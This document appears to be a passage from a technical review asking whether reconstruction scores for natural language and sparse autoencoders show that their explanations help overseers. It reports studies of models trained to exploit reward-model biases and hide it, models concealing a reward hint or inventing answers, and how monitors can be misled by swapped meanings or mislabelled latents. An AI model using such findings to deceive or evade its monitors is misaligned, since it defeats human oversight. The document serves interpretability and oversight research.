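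Private codes appeared in all five runs of the standard training method. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's explanations. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, and the overall score fell by 0.17–0.38. True claims stayed grounded, which they would not have if the new reconstructor were weaker.

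An NLA for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, showed a similar pattern. At the lowest threshold, 48% of the words its explanations listed as present in the text were grounded, but only 6% appeared in the text. This NLA's reconstruction score was only 0.19, so the result may not apply to NLAs that reconstruct better.

Denamganaï tried a similar swap on two of Anthropic's released NLAs. Each reconstructor compared an explanation with one true account of a conversation and several false ones, and Denamganaï measured how well it ranked the true account. On the Qwen NLA's explanations, the Gemma reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own, which was trained with the verbalizer, so there was no sign of a private code. On the Gemma NLA's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's, at least when the accounts kept their original wording. The Gemma NLA may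 therefore use a private code, but private codes can't explain most of the false claims in both NLAs.

### Why paraphrasing can miss a code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs and found little evidence of any. They paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, then measured FVE again. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting explanations to be more coherent or cutting them to two or three sentences lowered FVE more, but these changes also remove content.

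Dingeto ran comparable tests on the released Qwen NLA:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Both sets of results are evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or punctuation, but not against one that depends on the meanings of words. Paraphrase and translation preserve the literal content of a claim, even when the claim is false. If the reconstructor takes "market" to mean that Mia is in the forest, a French translation will contain "marché", and a reconstructor that understands French can use it in the same way. Denamganaï's proof that reconstruction scores cannot detect a consistent swap of meanings covers codes of this kind.

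Anthropic's tests are thus consistent with the synthetic stories. Anthropic tested large models, whose warm start and drift penalty may keep words close to their usual meanings, while the private codes appeared most clearly in tiny models with a few dozen possible words. Replacing the reconstructor would be a better test for codes in meaning, but no one has published results of this test for the Claude NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves think hidden codes would probably appear with enough training.

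### Models, judges and unverifiable claims

The worst confabulation rates come from open models that are much smaller than the ones overseers worry about most. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 does better, though most of its claims about specific details are still wrong. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of its claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than the 0.70 of their own normal NLA, whose claims were right far less often. This comparison is loose because the models and judges were different, but it doesn't support choosing the NLA with the higher score.

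Language models did nearly all of the judging, and the rates depend on their instructions. Zhang and Turner's judge gave partial credit and skipped claims it couldn't assess, while Lek and colleagues' judge counted any claim the source didn't support, so differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little. The comparison between the normal and false starts is more reliable because the same judge assessed both, and judging errors are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

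The larger limitation is that all these rates measure whether claims about the transcript are true, while an overseer mostly needs to know whether claims about the model's processing are true. Another evaluation, which Denamganaï quotes, found that nearly every NLA explanation made a claim that the context contradicted, so its researchers place little trust in the claims that can't be checked.

That is a reasonable default, but claims about a model's plans could be wrong more or less often than claims about the text. A verbalizer may invent a king's name because the activation doesn't contain it, while a plan that shapes the next sentence could be strongly represented and easier to describe. Yet an overseer can easily catch a false name by searching the transcript, while a false claim that the model intends to deceive its user would look the same to them as a true one.

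## Why a reconstruction score cannot certify what a reader learns

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can establish that a claim about a model's intentions is right. Nobody can check such a claim against the transcript either. The false claims described so far came from particular training runs, and a better training method might avoid them, but the proof covers every natural language autoencoder (NLA) because it depends only on how researchers compute the score.

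### Swapping the words

The argument has three premises:

1. A reconstruction score compares original activations with rebuilt ones and uses nothing else.
2. If the verbalizer renames its texts consistently and the reconstructor undoes the renaming, the rebuilt activations stay the same.
3. A reader takes the words in their ordinary sense.

Write V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor, so that an activation h becomes the text V(h) and then the vector R(V(h)). Let σ be a rule that assigns every text a replacement and never gives two texts the same one, so that σ⁻¹ can undo it. Now relabel both halves of the NLA:

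V′(h) = σ(V(h)) and R′(t) = R(σ⁻¹(t))

R′(V′(h)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Every rebuilt activation is the same as before, so every reconstruction score is too. This includes the fraction of variance explained (FVE) and cosine similarity. It also includes KL divergence and loss recovered, which are computed by running the model on the same rebuilt activations.

Suppose σ swaps the words "complies" and "deceives" wherever they occur. The relabelled verbalizer then writes "the model deceives the user" where the original writes "the model complies with the user". The relabelled reconstructor swaps the word back and rebuilds the same vector, so if the original NLA has an FVE of 0.7, the relabelled one does too. But if the original uses the two words correctly 90% of the time, someone who reads the relabelled version at face value will be right only 10% of the time.

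Denamganaï also proves that relabelling the texts has exactly the same effect on a reader's success as leaving the texts alone and changing what the reader takes the words to mean. What a reader learns therefore depends on whether the NLA and the reader use words the same way, and the reconstruction score contains no information about that. If the relabelling is random, the reader does no better on average than with a text about something else.

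Some tests edit an explanation before rebuilding the activation. The proof does not cover them, because the reconstructor then reads text that the verbalizer did not write, but they can also miss a swap. Changing "complies" to "deceives" in the original NLA moves the rebuilt vector exactly as changing "deceives" to "complies" does in the relabelled one. The claim-flipping test from *Train the Model, Not the Reader* would therefore count both claims as equally grounded. Rewording "deceives" as "misleads" would expose this swap, but not a larger one that also exchanged the synonyms.

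### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that two NLAs with identical scores can differ completely in what their readers learn, but not that training produces such pairs. Denamganaï notes that the score may still correlate with what readers learn among the NLAs researchers actually train.

Ordinary training does favour ordinary English. Both halves of an NLA come out of the warm start using "complies" in its usual sense, and the drift penalty then makes it costly to change the meanings of words. The penalty is the KL divergence between the verbalizer's current word probabilities and those it had after the warm start. Suppose that for some activation the warm-started verbalizer gave "complies" a probability of 90% and "deceives" 1%. Swapping those probabilities would cost

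0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.9) ≈ 4.0 nats

The swap would therefore lower the verbalizer's total reward, although the reconstruction part of the reward would not change.

This protection is weaker where the warm start left the verbalizer without a preference. Suppose the verbalizer gave each of two kings' names a probability of 50%, whatever the activation. An NLA that learned to use the names correctly and one that learned to swap them would both incur a penalty of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per activation, and both could receive the same reconstruction reward. Only what the reconstructor had already learned about the names would favour the correct use. The penalty also preserves whatever the warm start taught, true or false, which may help explain why the NLA with the false warm start stayed false.

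An NLA trained in the usual way is therefore unlikely to swap "complies" and "deceives" wholesale. But this conclusion depends on knowing how the NLA was trained, so an overseer who knows only that its FVE is 0.7 cannot draw it.

### Remixing the code of a sparse autoencoder

A similar argument applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with numbers in place of words. Apart from a constant, an SAE rebuilds an activation as Wz, where W holds the latents' directions and z their values. For any invertible matrix M,

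Wz = (WM)(M⁻¹z)

For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary WM with the code M⁻¹z gives the same reconstruction as the dictionary W with the code z. If an autoencoder had no sparsity requirement and its encoder could compute any such code, all these dictionaries would get the same reconstruction score, even though each latent in WM could be a blend of thousands of latents in W.

A limit on L0 rules out nearly all of this freedom, because a typical M turns a code with 50 active latents into one in which almost every latent is active. The limit always allows reordering the latents, and multiplying a latent's values by a positive number while dividing its direction by the same number. Neither change matters to a reader as long as each label stays with its latent.

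Some harmful remixings survive too, and sparsity can even favour them. Suppose feature A means that a model is running a command and feature B means that the command deletes files. B never occurs without A, and both have strength 1 when active. Their directions are a and b, so the activation is a for an ordinary command and a + b for a deletion. Compare two dictionaries:

| | Directions | Ordinary command | Deletion |
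|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the features | a, b | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Remixed | a, a + b | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. If 30 of 100 tokens involve a command and 10 of those are deletions, the first dictionary needs 40 latent activations in total and the second needs 30. The average L0 falls from 0.4 to 0.3, so training for sparsity favours the second. This dictionary is wrong but wins because it needs fewer active latents, whereas the wrong dictionary in the earlier example of mixed features won because the SAE had too few latents available per token.

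The remixed latents still stand for real categories, commands that delete files and commands that don't, but a reader can easily mislabel them. Someone who looks at the strongest examples for the latent that stands for commands that don't delete files will see a variety of commands and may well label it "running a command". A monitor that relies on this label will miss every deletion.

Swapping the labels of two latents changes neither the reconstruction nor L0, so these metrics constrain labels as little as reconstruction constrains the words in an NLA explanation. Automated interpretability does test labels separately, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it can't distinguish a label that describes what a latent does from one that describes something correlated with it. The latter may fail when the data change.

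### Identifying an activation and describing it

Even if every word keeps its ordinary meaning, a reconstruction score may credit the wrong part of an explanation. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation with two clauses. The first identifies the activation by the words that trigger it, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second describes its role, supposedly a decision to break bad news gently. If the first clause is enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the second does not lower the score. Replacing the second with a false clause, such as "the model is estimating the reader's social class", changes the score only as far as the new wording changes the reconstructed activation.

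Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention could have shown that the model didn't use Texas to reach its answer, but a reconstruction score can't show that an explanation is wrong in this way. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would give both descriptions the same score.

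The best counterevidence comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and used the result to steer a model. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the rhyme, but this may only have made the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids that problem. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line in the system prompt that showed a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. Odd answers became much more common, and adding random vectors had less effect.

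The edit does not mention odd numbers, so the descriptive words must have carried information that the model used to choose its answer. This is also evidence against a swap of meanings, at least for these words. If the NLA had used "reward" to mean "penalty", the same edit should have pushed the model further towards even numbers.

Šekrst and Geld accept that descriptive words can move the reconstruction, and that the steering shows a causal link between the state and the choice. But they argue that this doesn't show what the state is, because a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions and a tendency towards one kind of output would all respond to the edit in the same way. They make the same objection to the experiment with more realistic test scenarios, because a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

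An overseer who wants to predict the model's choices may not need to settle whether the state is a belief, but one who wants to know whether the model is trying to deceive a grader does. Šekrst and Geld have the stronger argument about the score, because all the support for these explanations came from changing the model's activations and observing its behavior, and a high FVE would not have provided that support.

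### A parallel in brain decoding

Identifying an activation can take little information. In Chalnev's version of the method, the text could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Denamganaï quotes Chalnev's view that this mostly confirms that the cycle works, "not that the descriptions are good". Choosing one item from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, or ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. The topic, language and format of a passage could supply most of that information.

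Neuroscientists have met the same problem when reconstructing what a person is looking at from a brain scan. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two methods that translate scans into the inputs of an image generator. The original researchers behind one method had generated five images for each scan and shown the one most similar to the true picture. When Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the scan data so that it contained no information about the pictures, picking the best of five images still gave convincing results.

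The problem was harder to notice because the dataset's pictures fell into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and the same groups appeared in the training and test sets. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole group from training, often none of the predictions for that group's pictures matched the right group. Yet scores were still above chance on a standard test, which checks whether a prediction is closer to the true picture than to another picture from the test set. A method trained without skiing pictures might predict something like surfing, which is wrong but still closer to skiing than to a giraffe.

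These brain decoders failed on categories missing from their training data, and nobody has shown the same failure in NLAs, so the comparison is limited. But two of the precautions still apply. A test of whether an output is informative should include a control with unrelated evidence, and the wrong answers should be similar enough to the right one to be plausible.

### True accounts against close rivals

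Denamganaï built a test for NLAs with both precautions. It uses real conversations between people and chatbots, 96 for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the genre, what the user did and what the assistant did. The same model then wrote up to eight false versions of each account, each with one or two claims changed. In one conversation, the user is creating a "reality-shifting adventure", and a false version calls it a "time-traveling" one.

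Several filters were used to check that the true accounts were true and the rivals false. A judge model read the conversation and rejected 66 of the 400 proposed true accounts for Qwen. The new words in a rival could not appear anywhere in the conversation. The judge also had to prefer the true account to the rival in both orders, because it was strongly biased towards the first option. When it compared two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

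A reader then ranks the accounts, using an explanation, an activation or the transcript as evidence. The reader's score is the share of rivals that rank below the true account. Guessing gives 0.5, but a reader may do better without any useful evidence, since an edited sentence can sound less natural than the original. To measure this, Denamganaï reran each test with evidence from a different conversation and called the result the shuffled-evidence floor. The monitorability gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right evidence covers:

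gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language-model judge scored 0.615 on Qwen's explanations, against a floor of 0.563, so it gained 0.052 / 0.437 ≈ 12% of the possible improvement over the floor. The raw score alone would have made the judge's performance look more than twice as far above chance as the evidence justified.

Denamganaï also ran an easier version, called identification, in which the wrong answers are true accounts of eight other conversations. These are the gains for Qwen:

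| Reader and evidence | Identification | Rivals, original wording | Rivals, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, transcript | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Judge, explanation | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| NLA's reconstructor, explanation | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| NLA's reconstructor, activation | 60% | 18% | 2% |
| Linear probe, activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

The reconstructor acts as a reader. It turns each account into a vector and compares that vector with either the activation or the vector it rebuilds from the explanation. The linear probe is a simple model that uses the activation to predict a summary vector of the conversation.

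The readers that used explanations or activations could usually tell which conversation an account described, with gains of 58 to 74%, but they were much worse at telling whether its details were right. Paraphrasing the true account removed most of the gains from the reconstructor and the probe, and what remained was not statistically significant, so those readers had relied largely on its wording. The judge kept its small gain. For Gemma, the judge gained 77% on identification and about 25% on rival accounts with either wording. When given the transcript, the same judge gained 92 to 100%.

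The judge did not ignore the explanations, since its score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï added a nonsense word to both the true account and the explanation. The earlier swap of reconstructors showed that private codes can't explain the failure in both NLAs.

But some of the missing detail may never have reached the verbalizer. Each explanation describes one activation from near the end of the conversation, while an account may concern something the user asked much earlier. Consistent with this, when Denamganaï gave the probe the conversation's actual summary vector in place of its own prediction, its gain on the original wording rose from 17% to 81%. The summary vector could therefore express most of the differences between true and false accounts, but the probe could not recover them from the activation. An overseer who read explanations at many positions might do better. The near-perfect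 result for the transcript is also partly due to the filter, which had removed rival accounts that a judge with the transcript would accept.

This failure does not follow from the relabelling proof. Denamganaï conjectures a separate explanation: NLA training rewards text that separates one activation from another, and two accounts that differ in a single claim are nearly the same text, so a reconstructor that responds smoothly to wording gives them nearly the same vector.

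Training for reconstruction is probably not the only cause, because other tools had similar trouble. Denamganaï replaced Gemma's explanations with answers from an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations rather than to reconstruct them. The judge then gained 19% on rivals, between the results for the two NLAs. The oracle may be capable of more, since it was given only the request "Describe this text." and read a layer it had not been trained on. A list of the 30 next words each activation most favoured gave gains of only 2% for Qwen and 7% for Gemma.

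### Whether a hint caused the answer

All those accounts are about the text of the conversation, which an overseer can read anyway. Denamganaï's other experiment concerns a fact about the model's processing, where an NLA could add something. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, without writing out its reasoning. Some prompts contained a hint, such as a professor's opinion, answer metadata, a hidden grading function or information from unauthorized access.

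If the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, the true account was that the hint drove the answer. In a matching control prompt, the same hint pointed to the answer the model had already given without it, and if the model kept that answer, the true account was that the hint changed nothing. In both transcripts, a hint names a letter and the model answers with that letter, so a reader can't tell which account is true without seeing the run that had no hint.

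The hinted option is always wrong in the first kind of prompt and usually right in the controls. A reader could therefore score 0.82 on one of the two question sets by blaming the hint whenever the hinted option is wrong, without knowing anything about the model. Denamganaï removed this advantage by also scoring the readers on sets where every hint pointed to a wrong option.

The activation just before the answer contained information about whether the hint had caused that answer. A linear probe trained on labelled examples separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.73 and 0.72 on the two question sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. But none of the explanations at that position, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No reader of the explanations gained more than about 8% on judging whether the hint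 had caused the answer. The activation oracle's answers and the lists of likely next words did no better.

Denamganaï chose the position for Qwen because the probe worked best there out of nine candidates, so the Qwen figures may slightly overstate the probe's performance. Position also matters for the explanations. At the last token of the hint, they did repeat its content, but whether or not the hint changed the answer. An overseer who read them there would learn that the prompt contained a hint, which the transcript also shows, but not whether the hint had changed the answer.

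The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which was trained on labelled examples to detect one fact. The verbalizer had to summarize the activation in a few paragraphs, with no indication of what a reader would ask. An overseer who doesn't yet know what to look for is usually in the same position. If the hint's influence accounts for only a small part of the activation's variance, omitting it would barely lower the FVE, so training would do little to make the verbalizer mention it.

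## Whether better scores bring better results on oversight tasks

The relabelling proof does not settle whether reconstruction scores track usefulness among the tools researchers actually train. The evidence supports the claim that a tool becomes more useful as its score rises early in training. It is mixed on whether the higher-scoring of two different tools is more useful. For at least some tasks, it goes against the claim that further training on the score keeps making the same tool more useful.

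### Gains during Anthropic's training runs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. The explanations had to reveal facts the model could infer from the context, such as a user's gender or occupation. Results on all five tasks improved over training as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. Some gains were small. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers say a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks. The explanations became more informative, but these tests can't show that an overseer with the transcript would learn anything new from them.

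In a harder test, an AI agent had to find a planted fault in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. One of its habits was adding chocolate to recipes. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew its habits exploited errors in reward models.

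Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on ordinary text, for example, led agents to latents for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea that connected them.

NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. When agents could search the pretraining documents alone, search worked well and an NLA added nothing. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which favours tools that read activations.

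### Audits of real models

In real audits, NLAs have also produced leads that other methods then confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began. Across five such transcripts, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples and later found some that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in its original language.

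In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 explanations mentioned testing. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's own text never mentioned a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The method missed cases on a blackmail scenario, where the explanations mentioned testing less often than the model's own text did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens rarely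 fell in the short passage where the model mentioned it.

These cases are good evidence that NLAs can be useful. But none compares an NLA with another that reconstructs less well, so they are weak evidence on whether a better reconstruction score makes an NLA more useful.

NLAs have had less success with behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected surprising behaviours of ordinary models and tested which changes to a prompt removed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent then read each transcript and predicted whether a particular change would affect the behaviour.

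Access to an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle did not improve the agent's predictions for either of the two main models tested. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. But when changing the feature affected the behaviour, the NLA's explanations stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. Predicting the effect of an edit is only one use for an explanation, and the same kinds of tools have helped to find planted faults. The result mainly limits how far those successes generalise.

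Blasi Núñez and colleagues report mixed results from giving NLAs the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's at the same token, although the verbalizers had trained only on single activations. The explanations named the secret word for most models trained to conceal one. The NLAs were worse at detecting the broader misalignment that fine-tuning on bad advice can cause. They beat a baseline without access to activations but not the best specialised methods.

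### Comparing one NLA with another

Of Anthropic's three NLAs, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the NLAs had different training budgets and underlying models, and the verbalizer for Opus may be better at describing what it recovers. Still, anyone choosing among the three by FVE would have picked one that did worse on most of the tasks. Similarly, PSNR tracked quality within the portrait and forest scenes but not between them.

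FVE is no better for choosing a layer. In the test with the planted fault, explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs trained on layers two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the idea behind them. Each NLA's FVE measures how well it rebuilds its own layer, so it can't show which layer holds the fact an overseer needs.

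An NLA can also reach a high FVE largely by quoting the text. Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that takes 12 consecutive activations and reconstructs the last one. It reached an FVE of about 0.8, and its explanations copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for their ordinary NLA. A separate reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the passage instead of an explanation reached 0.64. Much of the 0.8 could therefore come from words the overseer can already read in the transcript. By the end of training, the 12-activation NLA was better than the ordinary one at revealing when a book was written, with no clear difference on the other tests.

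### Reconstruction and practical tasks for sparse autoencoders

Researchers have compared far more SAEs than NLAs. Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to test over 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven on reconstruction when L0 was below 100, but they did best on five of the eight measures, especially at L0 values between 40 and 200. The reconstruction ranking was still somewhat informative, since plain ReLU SAEs came last on it and also did worse than other designs on most of the other measures.

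The conflict was clearer for dictionary size. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction for every design, but it also made feature absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption means that a latent for a general concept stays inactive when a more specific latent activates instead, as in the earlier example of commands and deletions. A researcher who chose the largest dictionary for its reconstruction score would usually get general latents that miss more instances of their concepts, which is a serious fault in a monitor.

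A later audit by David Chanin, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin checked some of SAEBench's measures on synthetic data with known features. One measure tests whether removing a few latents can correct a biased classifier, such as one that relies on gender to guess a profession. It ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Another measure tests whether different concepts use separate latents, and SAEs scored worse on it as they trained on real activations. Chanin advises against using either measure, and they are two of the five on which Matryoshka SAEs led.

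Sparse probing was a more reliable measure. Its rank correlation with how closely the latents matched the true features ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the settings. However, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random parts also score fairly well on it.

Chanin's audit also helps explain why researchers keep using squared error. Squared error was the most stable measure and separated different SAEs most clearly. When Chanin compared four similar variants, the top-ranked variant under several of the other measures changed with each of three random seeds. Chanin notes that a stable measure can still measure the wrong thing, but an engineer making small improvements needs a measure that can detect them.

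### Probes and harmful intent

If better reconstruction makes SAEs more useful, newer designs should help researchers build better probes for detecting concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 classification tasks, using either raw activations or a small set of SAE latents. They then chose whichever method did best on validation data, as a researcher might. Adding SAE probes to the options didn't improve results on average, even when training examples were scarce or mostly of one class.

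SAE probes also did worse than ordinary ones when the labels contained errors, and often when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences.

They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probing results rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels note that newer designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, and conclude that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks. Reconstruction and probing results are still somewhat related, because SAEs of the same size gave better probes when their L0 was higher, and a higher L0 also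 improves reconstruction, but this comparison can't separate the effect of better reconstruction from the effect of less sparsity.

In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had similar results on a task that matters directly to overseers, detecting requests from users with harmful intentions. Some requests included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards), and the team tested its probes on jailbreaks that were absent from training. An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of about 0.999 on this new data. Probes that used a single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar data but did less well on the new data.

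Critics objected that both sets of results don't really test SAEs. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a probe limited to a few of its latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post made much the same point. This is a fair criticism of sparse probing as a test of whether an SAE has found the right features.

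However, the objection does not apply to another of the DeepMind team's measurements. They trained ordinary probes on an SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which directly tests whether the reconstructions keep the information. On test data like the training data, the probe's AUC fell by only 0.002. On the new data, which is the kind a monitor has to handle, it fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with an SAE retrained on chat data. If the AUC falls from 0.999 to 0.951, the probe will rate a harmless request as more suspicious than a harmful one in about 1 in 20 random pairs, instead of 1 in 1,000.

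Smith and colleagues recommend that SAE research focus much less on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but they found SAEs useful for exploring data. A latent that seemed to respond to question marks helped them notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. A probe could have learned this difference instead of harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to catch similar problems, but found that ordinary probes could reveal them too.

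### Three auditing tests for NLAs

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence on continued training, because they tracked the same NLAs' performance on several tasks as the reconstruction reward rose. They studied Qwen3-8B, using three kinds of test designed to resemble an auditor's work.

The latent-knowledge tests concern facts that Qwen picks up from a text but can't reliably report: a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. Bazzani and Mossing removed documents that gave the answer away. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 guess the answer from explanations of Qwen's activations at several points in each remaining document.

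The hint-influence test uses the misleading marks described earlier. Qwen received 30 questions with the correct option marked before each question with a wrong option marked. A judge read the explanation at the last mark and estimated the likelihood that that mark had caused Qwen's wrong answer. The test included 438 cases in which the mark had influenced Qwen and 438 in which it had not.

In the fabrication test, Qwen had to do clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which Qwen reliably invented an answer and did not admit it. A judge then looked for signs in the NLA explanations that Qwen knew the answer was false, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge falsely flagged about 1% of transcripts in which Qwen invented nothing. This test comes closest to catching deliberate deception, but its results varied so much between training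 runs that the researchers did not use it to compare NLAs.

They also tested whether explanations revealed a concept injected into the activations, a secret word, or a plausible method behind Qwen's immediate answer to a maths problem.

### After the first hundred iterations

Bazzani and Mossing trained four NLA designs with three random seeds each, for 500 iterations per run. Averaged over these 12 runs, every measure they tracked improved greatly in the first 100 iterations, which agrees with Anthropic's results. After that the measures diverged, although the reconstruction reward kept rising. The researchers suggest three explanations:

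| Measure | After iteration 100 | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hint influence, blogger's age | Little change | The activations may not contain the information |
| Maths method, book's period | Fell | The information is there but adds too little to the reward |
| Secret word, injected concept | Rose for most of training | The NLA is still learning to report it |

The explanation for the flat measures is plausible but unproven. Opus 4.8 is much worse at judging a blogger's age from the text than at the other two latent-knowledge tasks, so Qwen's activations may contain little information about age. For hints, Bazzani and Mossing cite the finding that NLAs did not help an agent predict the effects of prompt edits, but Denamganaï's probe results suggest the opposite.

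The measures that fell are the strongest evidence against the score. Explanations in these runs were limited to 150 tokens, so a detail that raises the reward can displace one that an auditor would find more useful. If this happens, further training makes the explanations less useful to auditors because it raises the reward. The maths result is somewhat weaker evidence than the result for books, because the judge could tell only whether a method was plausible, not whether Qwen had used it.

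More training also didn't steadily help when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took four checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 NLA and taught each one to answer questions about activations. All four beat a model without such preparation, but the warm-start checkpoint sometimes did better than those trained with reinforcement learning. So a developer can't rely on the reconstruction reward to decide when to stop training.

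### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing also tried adding a reward for accuracy, training some of their NLAs with it for 50 more iterations after iteration 500. Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the passage and four model-written continuations, then scored the explanation from 1 to 9. The researchers weighted this score to account for about half of the variation in the reward. The explanations' claims about the text became substantially more accurate, but the explanations became less likely to mention an injected concept. The other measures did not get meaningfully worse.

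An earlier attempt applied a penalty for false claims throughout training, and the explanations became vague. One passage described a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be wrong but much less informative. The shorter treatment mostly avoided this problem, raising a judge's vagueness rating only from 3.2 to 3.6.

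The judge's instructions for the shorter treatment are to neither reward nor penalize claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The extra reward therefore improves claims about the text, which an overseer can check anyway, but doesn't directly favor true claims about the model's processing over false ones.

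## Criteria for better interpretability metrics

Metrics that score explanations directly can mislead as badly as reconstruction scores, even though they are an obvious remedy if training on a reconstruction score can make explanations less useful. Researchers have seen this over years of using such metrics on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

### Automated interpretability scores

The most common replacement is automated interpretability, which scores a latent's description by how well a second model can use it to predict the latent's activity. In one version, simulation, the second model predicts an activation for every token. In detection, it picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it checks whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.

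These scores carry some information. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) compares them with a test that uses no descriptions, in which people try to find the one passage in a set that doesn't activate the same latent as the others. Across 56 latents, people's accuracy correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores.

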